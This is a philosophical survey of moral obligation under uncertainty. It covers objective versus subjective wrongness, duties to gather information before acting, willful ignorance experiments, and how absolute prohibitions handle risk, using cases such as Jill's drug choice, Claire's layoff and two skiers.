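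Richard Chappell, in *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), argues in support of this answer. If people cared above all about acting rightly, they would have a reason to make themselves incompetent, because little is morally required of people who can do little. Chappell imagines someone who will be able to help a lot, help a little or do nothing, and who will probably make the wrong choice and help only a little. She then learns that, through no fault of hers, she may lose the first two options. If she does, she will do nothing and do no wrong, but a conscientious person would still see the possible loss as bad news.

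Jill's duty would likewise be easier if the laboratory's machine broke down, because she could then give A with a clear conscience, but she would have no reason to hope for a breakdown. This answers the reviewer's question about motive but doesn't explain why people so often feel that they have discovered a duty they already had. Mason thinks this feeling proves little, because ordinary speech also supports the opposite view. If Jill gave A and later learned that B was the cure, she could say both that she should have given B and that she did as she ought.

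### Advice from someone who knows more

Suppose Jill's colleague Jack knows that B is the cure. She asks him what she ought to do, and he says she ought to give B. His answer seems true, even though her own evidence supported A before he spoke.

Zimmerman at first said that Jack was lying, but was morally obliged to. Mason finds this clumsy and suggests that Jack is reporting what his own evidence supports. Jill, whose evidence favored A, would ask Jack what he knew rather than tell him he was wrong. Littlejohn is unconvinced, because an adviser who knows more seems to disagree with Jill about what she ought to do, and they can't disagree if each is only describing their own evidence.

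In the case of Phoebe's promise, Spelman points out that telling her to turn on the light gives her evidence that it is 6 p.m. The prospective view can then also imply that she ought to turn it on. To remove this effect, he imagines that you say nothing and only judge that she is obliged to turn on the light. He sees no more reason to accept that judgment than to reject it.

If advice can change what someone ought to do, however, bad advice can become true because she trusts it. A review of *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* gives the example of someone who consults a trusted guru. If the guru recommends an act that he knows will be disastrous, her justified credences will then favor that act, so on Zimmerman's view he has told her the truth about what she ought to do.

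Kiesewetter thinks these problems arise from looking at the evidence at the wrong time. When Jill asks for advice, she still has time to learn something before she acts. A present fact can therefore count towards what she ought to do later if she would know it by then, had she done everything she had decisive reason to do in the meantime. If Jack is going to share what he knows, he can truthfully tell her that she ought to give B, and in doing so he answers the question she was asking herself.

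This would change what we say about the blood test. Jill has decisive reason to test today, and if she does, she will know by the time of treatment that B is the cure. It follows that it is already true, although she doesn't know it yet, that she ought to give B at that time. So a prospectivist can agree that the test reveals a duty she already has. But whether she should run the test today still has to depend on what she knows today.

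Zimmerman came to a similar view, but Kiesewetter objects to one detail of it. Zimmerman takes Jill to be asking what she would be obliged to do later if both she and Jack did everything they ought to do until then. In a case Kiesewetter calls "Jackass", Jack knows which drug is the cure but shrugs when Jill asks. She knows that if he had done his duty, she would be obliged to give B or C. On Zimmerman's reading, A must therefore be the wrong answer to her question, yet a conscientious doctor would give A. Kiesewetter instead assumes only that Jill does what she ought, and takes what Jack actually does as given. The drawback is that the truth of Jack's advice then depends partly on whether he decides to share what he knows.

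Advice doesn't clearly support the objective view either. Chappell points out that advisers who know more than the agent, but not everything, also speak correctly when they recommend the act with the best prospects. Suppose Jack has seen only a 95% accurate test that points to B. That result is too weak to justify the risk of giving B, so he should tell Jill to give A, although he knows that A is not objectively best.

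### How much of the dispute is about words

Graham, Zimmerman and Mason can all advise Jill to test. Zimmerman has argued that Graham's objectivism differs from his own view only in terminology, and Mason makes the same complaint. Graham says that an act can be wrong even though the agent ought to do it, where Mason would say that it is right but not the best possible. She thinks objectivists can say everything they need to with the word "best". The word is useful mainly for learning from mistakes, as when Jill discovers afterwards that blood type determines which drug is the cure.

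Holly Smith has turned the complaint into a dilemma. If Graham's theory recommends different acts from Zimmerman's, its recommendations are implausible. If it recommends the same acts, it is not a serious challenge to Zimmerman.

A little algebra shows how the second half of the dilemma can arise. Suppose again that an act is wrong to the extent that it falls short of the best act available, and that Jill wants to minimize the expected amount of wrongness. Write *u*(*a*) for the utility that act *a* would in fact have, and E for an average weighted by Jill's credences. Then:

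Expected wrongness of *a* = E[maximum of *u* over all acts] − E[*u*(*a*)]

The first term is the same for every act. In Jill's case it is 100, because one of B and C would cure John whatever the truth is. The act with the least expected wrongness is therefore the one with the highest expected utility. Expected wrongness is 5 for testing, 20 for giving A and 550 for gambling, the same ranking as in the table.

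To get different advice, Graham would need some other measure of wrongness. Suppose every wrong act scored an extra 10, and Jill's credence that B is the cure were already 0.99. Testing would certainly be wrong and would score 5 + 10 = 15. Giving B now would have an expected score of only 0.01 × (1100 + 10) = 11.1. To minimize her own expected wrongness, Jill would then skip the test and take a 1% risk of killing John, even though testing has an expected utility of 95 and giving B now only 89. Graham doesn't have to accept this measure, but it gives the kind of implausible advice that Smith has in mind.

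Chappell suspects that the two sides are emphasizing different parts of a view they share. On that view, a conscientious person's ultimate concern is objective and comes in degrees, but she should choose the act with the best prospects. This seems right about whether to test, but it doesn't settle everything, because people also use the idea of wrongdoing to decide what they owe each other.

Kiesewetter discusses a case from Judith Jarvis Thomson in which Billy comes home and flips his light switch, as he does every evening. Through coincidences that nobody could have predicted, this causes a flash of electricity next door that badly burns his neighbor, Alice. Everyone can agree that flipping the switch was sensible and turned out badly, but they may still disagree about whether Billy violated a duty to Alice. Zimmerman holds that people have rights against others' imposing risks on them,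 rather than against harm as such. Littlejohn notes that people who cause harm would then apparently owe no compensation unless their acts were risky from their own point of view.

Philosophers also disagree about whether ignorance of values can change a person's duty. Zimmerman thinks that duty depends on a person's evidence about values as well as facts. Littlejohn describes a father choosing between two vaccines that protect his daughter equally well against cervical cancer. One also protects her against a sexually transmitted virus, and he rejects it because he wants the risk to deter her from sex before marriage. If his moral outlook counts as part of his evidence, the prospective view may imply that his choice was permissible. A prospectivist who measures outcomes by their true value can say that he chose wrongly, however sure he was of his moral outlook.

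Prospectivists also have to decide how to judge someone who should have known more. Suppose Jill could have tested John's blood last week but didn't bother, and now the laboratory is closed. Zimmerman bases duty on the evidence she has, not the evidence she would have had if she had done the test. On his view she is right to give A today, and if she did anything wrong, it was failing to test last week.

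## Whether there is a moral duty to inform oneself

Almost everyone thinks a driver should look behind the car before reversing. If she doesn't look and hits a child, she can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know the child was there. Even if nobody was there, she seems to have done something wrong, as Jill did if she had no good reason to skip last week's test.

Gideon Rosen calls such duties "procedural epistemic obligations". Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, quotes his definition, which says that they require people to take steps to inform themselves about matters that might affect whether their conduct is permissible. Harman (2011) points out in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* that this is a duty to take steps, not to end up knowing. It requires only the precautions a person of ordinary prudence would take. Pongiglione uses the example of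 a car. On Rosen's account, a driver who checks her mirrors and looks over her shoulder has done her duty, even if a child was crouching where she couldn't see.

It is harder to explain where this duty comes from. A consequentialist can say that looking has the higher expected value. But many moralists are deontologists, who think that people also have duties that don't reduce to producing good outcomes, such as duties to keep promises and to treat employees justly. Some deontologists also hold that a person's duty depends on what she believes about her situation, and Holly Smith has argued that they cannot explain why the driver should look.

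### Smith's argument

An objective rule might require people to keep their promises, while the subjective version requires them to do what they believe will keep them. H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross both defended subjective theories. Swenson (2016) writes in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information* that these theories are attractive because they are easier to follow. People often break promises by accident, but they rarely fail by accident to do what they believe will keep them.

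*The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting* (Smith 2014) argues that these theories have a "fatal flaw". Its main example is Claire, a human resources manager who has to lay off either Max or Mina. Justice requires her to lay off the less productive one. If she doesn't know who that is, the second-best solution is to lay off whoever joined most recently, which is Max. Claire has no belief about who is less productive, but she could find out today and lay that person off tomorrow, and it seems clear that she should.

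One explanation is that people have a duty to gather information, independent of any other duty. But a duty to investigate whenever one is uncertain would be bad advice, since it would require a paramedic to do research while a patient bled. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) likewise rejects a duty to question all of one's beliefs, and adds that a duty to reflect "to some reasonable degree" is too vague to help. A more exact rule would need a reason for requiring that much inquiry and no more, and Smith doesn't think anyone has one.

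The other explanation is that the duty derives from other duties. If you have promised to meet a friend at the airport at 9:30 and the drive takes 45 minutes, you have a derivative duty to leave by 8:45. Perhaps Claire ought to investigate because it will help her to do her duty tomorrow. Smith puts this in terms of "deontic value", a measure of how weighty a duty is, so that saving a life has more of it than keeping a minor promise. On this view, Claire has a duty to investigate if and only if she believes that doing so would lead her to produce the most deontic value.

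This works well for an objective theory. If Mina is less productive, Claire ought to lay her off whether Claire knows it or not, and investigating makes Claire more likely to lay off Mina. But on a subjective theory, tomorrow's duty depends on what Claire believes tomorrow. If she investigates, she will have a duty to lay off the person she then believes is less productive. If she doesn't, she will have a duty to lay off Max. She will do her duty in either case, so investigating is better only if fulfilling one of these duties is worth more than fulfilling the other.

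Smith argues that breaking a promise has negative value but keeping one has a value of zero. Suppose Kate asks Devon to look after her cat next week, and Fred asks him to look after his goldfish. Either friend could easily find someone else. A promise to Kate would be weightier, because it would be worse to neglect a cat than a goldfish, but this gives Devon no reason to make that promise rather than the other. If fulfilling a weightier promise were worth more, people would have to seek out the most onerous promises they could keep. Smith thinks the same is true of any duty that people create for themselves, including by learning something.

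Her argument against a derivative duty can be set out as follows:

1. Claire has a derivative duty to investigate only if she believes that investigating would produce more deontic value than not investigating.
2. On a subjective theory, she creates a duty for herself whichever she does, and she will fulfill it.
3. Fulfilling a duty that one has created has a value of zero.
4. Investigating and not investigating therefore both have a value of zero, so she has no duty to investigate.

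The same reasoning would excuse the driver who reverses without looking. If she looked and saw a child, she would acquire a duty not to reverse. Because she doesn't look, she never believes that reversing would hurt anyone, so she doesn't break a rule against doing what she believes will hurt people.

### Swenson's appeal to ideals

Swenson accepts what Smith says about promises but thinks Claire's choice differs from Devon's. He compares two business owners, one of whom pays her employees a living wage. The other can't afford to, so she pays them as close to a living wage as she can. Both do what they ought, but there is something regrettable about the second owner's conduct, because she falls short of what justice would ideally involve. Swenson proposes that, other things being equal, an act has more deontic value the closer it comes to such an ideal.

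The ideal for promises is to keep all the promises one has made. Devon achieves it by keeping his promise about the goldfish, and he would achieve it equally well if he promised nothing. The ideal for layoffs is to lay off the person one believes is least productive. Claire should investigate, because laying off Max while she remains ignorant is only the second-best solution. Swenson can also agree with Smith that fulfilling a created duty earns no positive value, by giving zero value to acts that achieve the ideal and negative value to acts that fall short.

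Sometimes two ideals compete. Daisy's daughter is seriously ill, and Daisy doesn't know which clinic is best. If she finds out, she will have to take her daughter to a distant clinic and break a promise to give a lecture. If she doesn't, she can use the local clinic and keep her promise. Swenson adds a second principle for such cases, that achieving the more significant ideal has more value. Daisy's duty to her daughter matters more than her promise to lecture, so she should do the research.

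These verdicts are plausible, but Swenson reaches them by asking which choices would be regrettable, and he treats our conviction that Claire has a duty to investigate as evidence for the values that explain it. This may show that a subjective theory can be made consistent with the conviction, but it is less useful to a manager who wonders whether she has to investigate at all.

Lee-Stronach, in *Duty and Ignorance*, has three further complaints:

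- Coming closer to an ideal isn't always better. If Claire could learn who is less productive only by violating her employees' privacy, she would achieve one part of the ideal, but in a way that might deprive it of its value.
- Regret may not rank the options. Suppose a third employee, Manuel, is also at risk. Productivity favors laying off Manuel, the number of dependents favors laying off Mina, and fairness favors laying off Max. Whatever Claire does will be regrettable compared with something else she could have done.
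- Swenson doesn't explain what to do about probabilities. If an investigation would identify the right person 99% of the time, his principles don't settle whether Claire should carry it out.

Swenson's ideal also refers only to what Claire believes. Suppose she knows that the office gossip is no more reliable than a coin toss, but also knows that she always ends up believing it. After ten minutes of gossip, she could lay off the person she believed was least productive, which is all the ideal requires. An afternoon reading the personnel files would bring her no closer to meeting it. Anyone who thinks she should read the files must therefore care whether her belief is true.

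### The moral value of information

Lee-Stronach's own solution is to calculate what the investigation is worth, as Jill did with the blood test. Smith set aside people who are merely uncertain and concentrated on those who have false beliefs or no relevant beliefs. Lee-Stronach replies that these groups overlap. Claire may not believe that Max is less productive, or that Mina is, and still be about equally confident of each. If she has a credence of about 0.5 in each, and laying off the wrong person has a value of −1, her options look like this:

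| What Claire does | If Max is less productive | If Mina is less productive | Expected deontic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lays off Max without investigating | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Lays off Mina without investigating | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Investigates (99% accurate) and follows the result | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The investigation is worth 0.49, so Claire ought to investigate unless doing so has a moral downside at least as great. Lee-Stronach also allows that she may have too little evidence for an exact credence. If her credence that Max is less productive is between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected value of laying him off is between −0.6 and −0.4, and investigating is better throughout that range.

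Claire has no safe option like drug A, which made the 95% accurate test worthless to Jill. If her credences are exactly even, an appraisal that is right only 60% of the time is still worth 0.1. These figures include no credit for taking on a weightier duty. Her highest possible score is zero, as Smith insists, and investigating is better only because it makes a negative score less likely.

Lee-Stronach concludes that deontologists should reject the first premise. Claire can have a duty to investigate because of her credences, even if she doesn't believe outright that investigating will turn out best. But credences alone wouldn't solve the problem. Claire scores −1 in the table if she stays ignorant and lays off Max when Mina is less productive. On the theory Smith is attacking, she has then done what she should, so she would score zero. She would also score zero if she investigated and followed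 the result, so she would have nothing to gain by investigating, whatever her credences. Investigating comes out ahead only because the calculation scores Claire by whether she lays off the right person, and uses her credences to work out how likely that is.

Smith had doubts about combining deontic value with probabilities. If laying off someone who is certainly the least productive has a value of 2, she asks, does laying off someone with a 90% chance of being the least productive have a value of 1.8? And if the chance is only 40%, is the value a small positive number or a negative one? Scoring by the facts removes much of this difficulty, because Claire no longer needs a separate duty for each level of confidence. She has one duty and various chances of fulfilling it. It is still disputable whether every duty can be given a number. Lee-Stronach points out that decision theorists have versions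 of their theory for people who dislike risk or think some values can't be compared, and that nobody has proved deontology incompatible with all of them.

False beliefs expose a more serious limitation. If Claire is wrongly 99% confident that Max is less productive, laying him off now has an expected value of −0.01, the same as investigating, so by her own credences she gains nothing by investigating. If we think she should still investigate, we have to say that her confidence was unreasonable given her evidence, or that she should have questioned it earlier.

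### Inquiry as part of the original duty

Some deontologists reject this kind of table. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) argues that multiplying values by probabilities makes sense for people who want to produce as much of something as possible, whereas a deontologist thinks rules apply directly to what people intentionally do.

Tenenbaum's example is the duty to cook a vegetarian meal for a vegetarian guest. It would be absurd if this duty applied only to hosts who knew their guest was vegetarian, since a host who loved meat could then avoid it by not asking. The duty is to cook a vegetarian meal if the guest is vegetarian, and a host who isn't sure can comply only by finding out. Asking is therefore part of what the duty requires, and no separate duty to ask is needed. Lee-Stronach mentions this argument as a reply to Smith's attack on freestanding duties, but it doesn't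 fit neatly into either of Smith's categories.

On Tenenbaum's account, the host should keep inquiring until she knows whether her guest eats meat, and then stop. She is negligent if she stops after learning that the guest has lived all her life in Texas, because this makes it likely that the guest eats meat but doesn't settle the question. But once the guest has told her that she is vegetarian, calling the guest's friends to check is a waste of time.

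If the host can't find out, Tenenbaum thinks the duty no longer applies, because she can't intentionally comply with it. If she could find out only by torturing the guest's evil twin, he thinks the duty not to torture defeats it. She may still have related duties, such as trying to serve something suitable. Tenenbaum says much the same about a man who has forgotten, through no fault of his own, what he promised his wife. If yogurt is the most likely thing, but still not very likely, he doesn't have to buy it merely because it gives him the best chance of keeping his promise.

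It is less clear how Tenenbaum can explain why people should check more carefully when more is at stake. He imagines charging children $20 to pet his llama, Larry, who he knows doesn't spit. Laura hates being spat on by llamas, but he can let her pet Larry. Then he learns that she is severely allergic to llama saliva and would be in agony for the rest of her life if Larry spat on her. He should now refuse, although he has learned nothing new about Larry. Someone who weighs outcomes by their probability can say that the small chance of spitting now carries a much greater harm. Tenenbaum has to say that he may no longer know that Larry won't spit, because knowledge may be harder to have when the stakes are higher. Some philosophers accept this, but Tenenbaum admits he can't settle the matter.

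On Tenenbaum's account, when the host asks about her guest's diet, she finds out what an existing duty requires rather than creating a new one. The same can be said of Claire. Her duty is to lay off the less productive employee, and if she stays ignorant and lays off the wrong one, she hasn't replaced that duty with an easier one that she fulfills. Lee-Stronach mentions this kind of reply but thinks deontologists don't need it, because they can just reject the first premise. Yet his table depends on something like it, since laying off the wrong person counts against Claire there even when she didn't know. The second premise is therefore the one to give up. Smith may well be right that keeping a promise earns no credit, but the goldfish case has little bearing on Claire's, because she has a duty of justice before she learns anything.

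Subjective theories lose some of their appeal without this premise. Claire can investigate as carefully as anyone could ask and still lay off the wrong person one time in a hundred. But her credences still determine what she ought to do today, so she can use the theory to decide, and nobody has to blame her for that mistake.

### How much a person has to find out

If the duty to inquire comes from other duties, it should be stronger when more is at stake. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero has proposed such a rule, and Gwen Bradford goes further. According to Pongiglione, Bradford holds that ignorance is blameworthy if it will cause very serious harm, almost regardless of how much effort it would have taken to remove.

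One of Guerrero's own examples shows why the size of the harm can't be the only consideration. Clint has two switches for his kitchen light. Flipping the eastern one gives someone in New York a heart attack through an obscure chain of causes. The harm is serious, but nobody would expect Clint to investigate his light switches. He has no reason to think he would find anything, so on any sensible credences the expected benefit of looking is close to zero.

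Pongiglione thinks we should first consider the quality of the existing information, and only then the effort needed to get it. If the inventor of Clint's switches has recorded the danger in a notebook locked in a safe, Clint is not to blame for missing it. Samuel, who buys Bethal potatoes in South Africa in 1958, is in a similar position. The farms treated prison laborers brutally, but few people knew this until a widely reported boycott in 1959. If he is still buying the potatoes in 1960 because he hasn't heard about the abuse, we would judge him less leniently, though he is no more aware of his ignorance than before.

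This goes against a view called volitionism, on which people are to blame for their ignorance only if they at some point realized they should find out more and chose not to. Pongiglione describes two Amazon customers who would cancel their subscriptions if they believed the company mistreated its workers. Josh has heard that it does but doesn't look into it, while Mary has heard nothing. A volitionist could blame Josh if he realized he should look into it, but would have to excuse Mary however easily she could have found out. Pongiglione thinks this excuses too many people.

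Blaming Mary is also difficult, because she might have looked into so many things. The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained in 1986 that information technology had made the burden of knowing about the effects of one's actions almost unbearable. Researching a hundred purchases for ten minutes each would take nearly 17 hours. Pongiglione cites a proposal by the political theorist Steve Vanderheiden to give the more demanding duties to states, firms and other collectives, which can process more information than individuals. An inspector who visits a factory can save thousands of customers from having to investigate it themselves.

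Hartford (2019), in *How Much Should a Person Know?*, doubts that any rule for how much individuals should find out will work. In her example, Bob's factory releases massive amounts of waste into its surroundings, and he obviously ought to find out whether the waste is making the neighbors ill. But no one could meet the same standard for every easily available fact about what we buy, say and vote for, and a standard relaxed enough for people to meet would excuse ignorance that seems inexcusable in particular cases.

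Guerrero's rule doesn't resolve this, because people can match their efforts to the stakes only if they know that something is at stake. Hartford thinks we must also have some duty to discover where our conduct raises moral questions, and this duty has no obvious limit. A person could spend her time on the inquiries that seem likely to do the most good per hour. That seems sensible, but it makes other people's ignorance hard to judge. If Mary knows nothing about Amazon, she may have been careless, or she may have spent her time learning about something worse.

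### Choosing not to know

Bob might also investigate and then dwell on the few inconsistent findings because they let him carry on as before. Hartford thinks he would still be to blame, since his ignorance would come from his interest in saving money. Experiments suggest that many people avoid investigating at all when they might not like the answer.

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published the classic experiment in 2007. In its game, which Big Think calls the "moral wiggle room" task, one player chooses between $5 and $6, and her choice also affects what a second player gets. In one version, the second player gets $5 if the first takes $5, but only $1 if she takes $6. In the other version, the second player's amounts are reversed, so taking $6 is better for both. The first player doesn't know which version she is playing, but she can find out for free before she chooses.

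*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combines the results of experiments like this one, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. When participants could easily learn how their choices would affect others, 40% declined the information. Altruistic behavior was 15.6 percentage points less common when participants had this choice than when they received the information automatically. If the whole difference came from the 40% who declined, about 39% of them (15.6/40) would have acted altruistically had they been told the facts.

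Some of the people who declined may have been incurious or in a hurry, and others would have taken the extra dollar anyway. But Vu and colleagues also report evidence consistent with people using ignorance as an excuse to act selfishly while still thinking well of themselves. Vu suggests that strongly moral language may make this worse by threatening people's self-image, though this idea needs more systematic testing. Vu recommends making the ethical choice the default instead. The experiments involve simple choices where the relevant facts are easy to get, so the 40% figure is not a good estimate of how many factory owners would avoid a report on their waste.

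The game is awkward for a theory that ties duty to belief, because a decider who doesn't look can defend her choice. Suppose she thinks the two versions are equally likely. The other player's expected payoff is then $3 whichever option she chooses, so she may as well take the $6. She doesn't believe she is hurting anyone, and given what she knows, she isn't being ungenerous. If she looked first and then always chose the option that gave the other player $5, she would lose 50 cents on average and the other player would gain $2. The only thing she might have done wrong is not looking, and on Smith's reading of subjective deontology she had no duty to look.

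## Absolute prohibitions when the facts are uncertain

Claire can weigh her duty to lay off the right person against the trouble of finding out who that is. But absolutists believe that some moral rules are absolute prohibitions, which no amount of good can outweigh. Elizabeth Anscombe, for instance, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. Her rule is clear for a judge who knows that the defendant is innocent, but it doesn't settle what to do if there is a 1% chance that he is.

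### Any chance, or only certainty

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to extend an absolute prohibition to cases where the facts are uncertain. It could forbid every act that has any chance of breaking it, only acts that are certain to break it, or only acts whose chance of breaking it exceeds some limit.

If an absolute prohibition rules out every act that has any chance of violating it, almost nothing is permissible. Driving a friend to the airport might kill a pedestrian, and going to the cinema might break a forgotten promise. Finding out more wouldn't help, because evidence hardly ever brings a probability down to zero. Suppose a judge is 50% confident that a defendant is innocent, and she can order independent tests that are each right 95% of the time. After one result that points to guilt, her confidence in his innocence falls to 5%.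 After three such results it is about 1 in 7,000, and after ten about 1 in 6 trillion. Because it never reaches zero, she would not be allowed to convict him however many tests she ordered.

Decision theorists can model this strict view by ranking acts according to their chance of breaking the rule and using all other goods only to break ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result "implausibly fanatical", since people would have to minimize that chance no matter what else they gave up. They would also have to run every test expected to lower it, even slightly.

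If an absolute prohibition on punishing the innocent applies only when the judge is certain that the defendant is innocent, it hardly ever applies. A judge is never completely sure of this, so she could punish someone who was 99% likely to be innocent if enough good would come of it.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that absolutists can give enough guidance if they ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. But they then have to set a limit, and it is hard to see why a 5% risk should be acceptable if a 6% risk is absolutely wrong.

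In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney (2018) tries to derive a limit instead of picking one. In one example, a fan has tickets to a big game this afternoon but vaguely remembers promising to help his friend Petunia paint her house, and he can't reach her to ask. For an absolutist, breaking a promise is the worst result and keeping one is the best. If he made no promise, painting the house and enjoying the game both fall in between. If the chance that he promised is 50%, the options compare as follows.

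| Result at least as good as | Chance if he paints | Chance if he goes to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 100% | 100% |
| Painting without having promised | 100% | 50% |
| Seeing the game without having promised | 50% | 50% |
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% |

Painting does at least as well in every row and better in two, so he has no good reason to choose the game. If the chance that he promised were 49%, the third row would read 49% and 51%, and the argument would no longer apply. The limit is therefore 50%, or somewhat less if he is also unsure whether he would enjoy the game.

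This limit is less arbitrary than 5%, but it is very lax for serious matters. A judge could sentence a man who had a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney replies that the argument sets only a minimum standard, and that absolutists may find other grounds for a stricter one.

### Two skiers

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith think that any limit leads to contradictory advice. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), they imagine two skiers on different slopes, each of whom will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You believe that you ought to shoot a skier who means to kill but must never shoot one who doesn't realize what he is doing, and you can't tell which kind either skier is.

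Suppose the limit is 5%, and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. You may shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so you may not shoot both.

One reply is that each shot is a separate act and only has to meet the limit on its own. Jackson and Smith then suppose that you can kill both skiers with one bullet. That single act would carry a risk of 7.84%, which is over the limit, but it is hard to believe that you may kill them with two bullets and not with one.

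Huemer shows that the problem affects every view that gives one consideration "lexical priority" over another, meaning that no amount of the second can outweigh the first. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose you have $20,000 to give away, and two struggling artists each need $10,000. If you help either one, the chance that he or she will produce a masterpiece is just below the limit. Each gift is a mistake when considered separately, because the money would do more good among the poor. But if you fund both artists, the chance of at least one masterpiece is above the limit, so you ought to make both gifts.

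Criminal courts face the same difficulty on a large scale. Suppose courts convict people only when the chance of innocence is 1 in 20,000, a thousandth of the 5% limit. After a million convictions, they would expect to have punished about 50 innocent people, and would almost certainly have punished at least one. If the limit applies to the whole series of convictions, no large country may have criminal courts. If it applies to each jury's own record, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need to be 99% sure of the next defendant's guilt, while a new jury would need to be only 95% sure.

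### Whose risk, and which choice

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, reply that if the rule is based on what individuals are entitled to object to, the limit should apply to each person separately. Each skier can object to the 4% risk that he is innocent and will be shot. Nobody can object to the 7.84% risk that at least one of them is innocent, so you may shoot both skiers, however many bullets you use. Courts may also go on convicting people, as long as each defendant's chance of innocence is low enough.

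This works only if the risks fall on different people. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, describes a patient with three life-threatening conditions, each of which needs a drug that might harm her. If each drug has a 4% chance of harming her, a doctor may give any one of them, but the three together have an 11.5% chance and so exceed the limit on acceptable risk.

Huemer gives a more damaging example. A soldier in a just war can end it by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can also end it by having a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroying that city with a nuclear missile, which would kill a million innocent people. Either way, he would save many times more lives than he took. If the limit is 10% per person, he may not shoot the brother, but he may launch the missile, because each resident of the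 ten cities has only a 10% chance of being killed. To avoid this conclusion, defenders of the individual limit would also have to consider the total number of victims.

Patrick Hawley's reply, *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008), considers the total risk. By Lee-Stronach's account, Hawley would first eliminate every option whose risk is above the limit, then choose the best of the rest. This eliminates shooting both skiers, so you shoot one and let the other avalanche happen. The view is consistent, but it means letting ten people die to avoid a risk you would have taken to save them if there had been only one skier.

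Sometimes the first step also eliminates every option. Lee-Stronach imagines thirty patients who each have a 90% chance of responding to drug A and a 10% chance of responding to drug B. The wrong drug harms the patient, and every patient must be treated. Even if the limit on the chance of harming someone is 95%, the doctor may not give everyone drug A, because the chance of harming at least one patient is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Giving everyone drug B is far riskier. A second absolute rule forbids giving a patient the drug that is more likely to harm them, which excludes giving B to only some patients. Yet giving everyone drug A is plainly the right choice.

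Tarsney thinks absolutists should judge each choice separately and not assess combinations of choices. Someone who could shoot either skier alone is making two choices, even if he shoots both with one bullet. The drawback is that if the only possible shot would hit both skiers, he has just one choice, with a risk of 7.84%, so he has to let all twenty people die.

Tarsney accepts that this is a real drawback, but argues that absolutists can't avoid a similar one. Suppose a woman may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. Then a thousand people in different places may each do the same. It seems to follow that she may do it a thousand times herself, or all at once by pressing a single button. It shouldn't matter if she first learns that exactly ten of her thousand targets are innocent, or even learns their names. But then she would be knowingly killing ten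 innocent people to save 10,000, which absolutists forbid. They have to reject one of these steps, and none is easy to reject.

### A reason not to look

A limit also affects whether people want to find out more. Suppose an artillery officer wants to shell a building that is probably an enemy command post. The limit is a 5% risk that the people inside are civilians, and the present risk is 4%. A drone is already overhead, so he can check for free. There is a 10% chance that the pictures would raise the risk to 31%, and otherwise they would lower it to 1%. These average to the present 4%, as they should (0.1 × 31 + 0.9 × 1).

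The officer may shell the building now, but if he looks first, he has a one in ten chance of having to call off the attack. If he wants to go ahead, he has a reason not to look. Yet looking and keeping to the limit would reduce his chance of killing civilians by mistake from 4% to 0.9%.

The table gives destroying the building a value of 60 and compares two ways of treating the risk. In the first row, the officer stays within the limit and otherwise cares only about destroying the building. In the second, he has no limit but counts an attack on civilians as a loss of 1000.

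| How he treats the risk | Shell now | Look, then decide | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays within a 5% limit | 60 | 54 | −6 |
| Counts the risk as a cost | 20 | 45 | 25 |

In the second row, shelling now is worth 60 − (0.04 × 1000) = 20. If he looks first, he shells nine times in ten, and shelling is then worth 60 − (0.01 × 1000) = 50. Otherwise he holds his fire.

The incentive reverses if the risk starts above the limit. At 6%, he would want a check that had a 90% chance of lowering the risk to 4% and a 10% chance of raising it to 24%, because he can't attack without one. A limit therefore encourages people to investigate when the risk is above it and discourages them when the risk is already below it.

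Christopher Jay has raised a related objection that, under one form of subjective consequentialism, an act's permissibility can depend on an arbitrary choice of which possible results to investigate. Forschler (2022), in *Reply to Jay on Subjective Consequentialism and Deontic Variance*, answers that this is harmless because it may follow from the best strategy for people who are uncertain and can consider only a limited number of things. That seems right for someone who must choose where to direct limited attention, but it doesn't excuse the officer, who could look at the pictures without giving anything up and would rather not know.

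### Requiring a check, or pricing the risk

An absolutist could add a separate duty to check, but Holly Smith's objections to a freestanding duty to gather information would then apply. One is that it is hard to say how much inquiry such a duty requires. The duty to check also can't be absolute, because the officer would then never stop looking.

Lee-Stronach offers absolutists another way to explain why the officer should look. He distinguishes prohibitions that depend only on the act from those that also depend on what else the person could do. He proves that no rule of the first kind can satisfy a short list of modest conditions, such as permitting some risky acts and forbidding others. But he thinks few if any absolutists are committed to such a rule. If the alternatives matter, a 4% risk might be wrong for an officer who could reduce it by looking at a screen, and acceptable for one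 who could not check.

Huemer prefers to give up absolute prohibitions. If the reason against killing an innocent person has a large but finite weight, then the reason against taking a 4% chance of killing one has 4% of that weight. This removes the need for a limit and gives the officer a reason to check, but it also means that some amount of good could justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person.

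Lazar and Lee-Stronach try to avoid that conclusion in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), which defends absolutism using ordinary expected utility theory. They cap the value of lesser goods. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100, while killing an innocent person has a value of −1000. Saving lives can then never justify certainly killing an innocent person, but saving enough of them can justify a risk of killing one of up to 10%.

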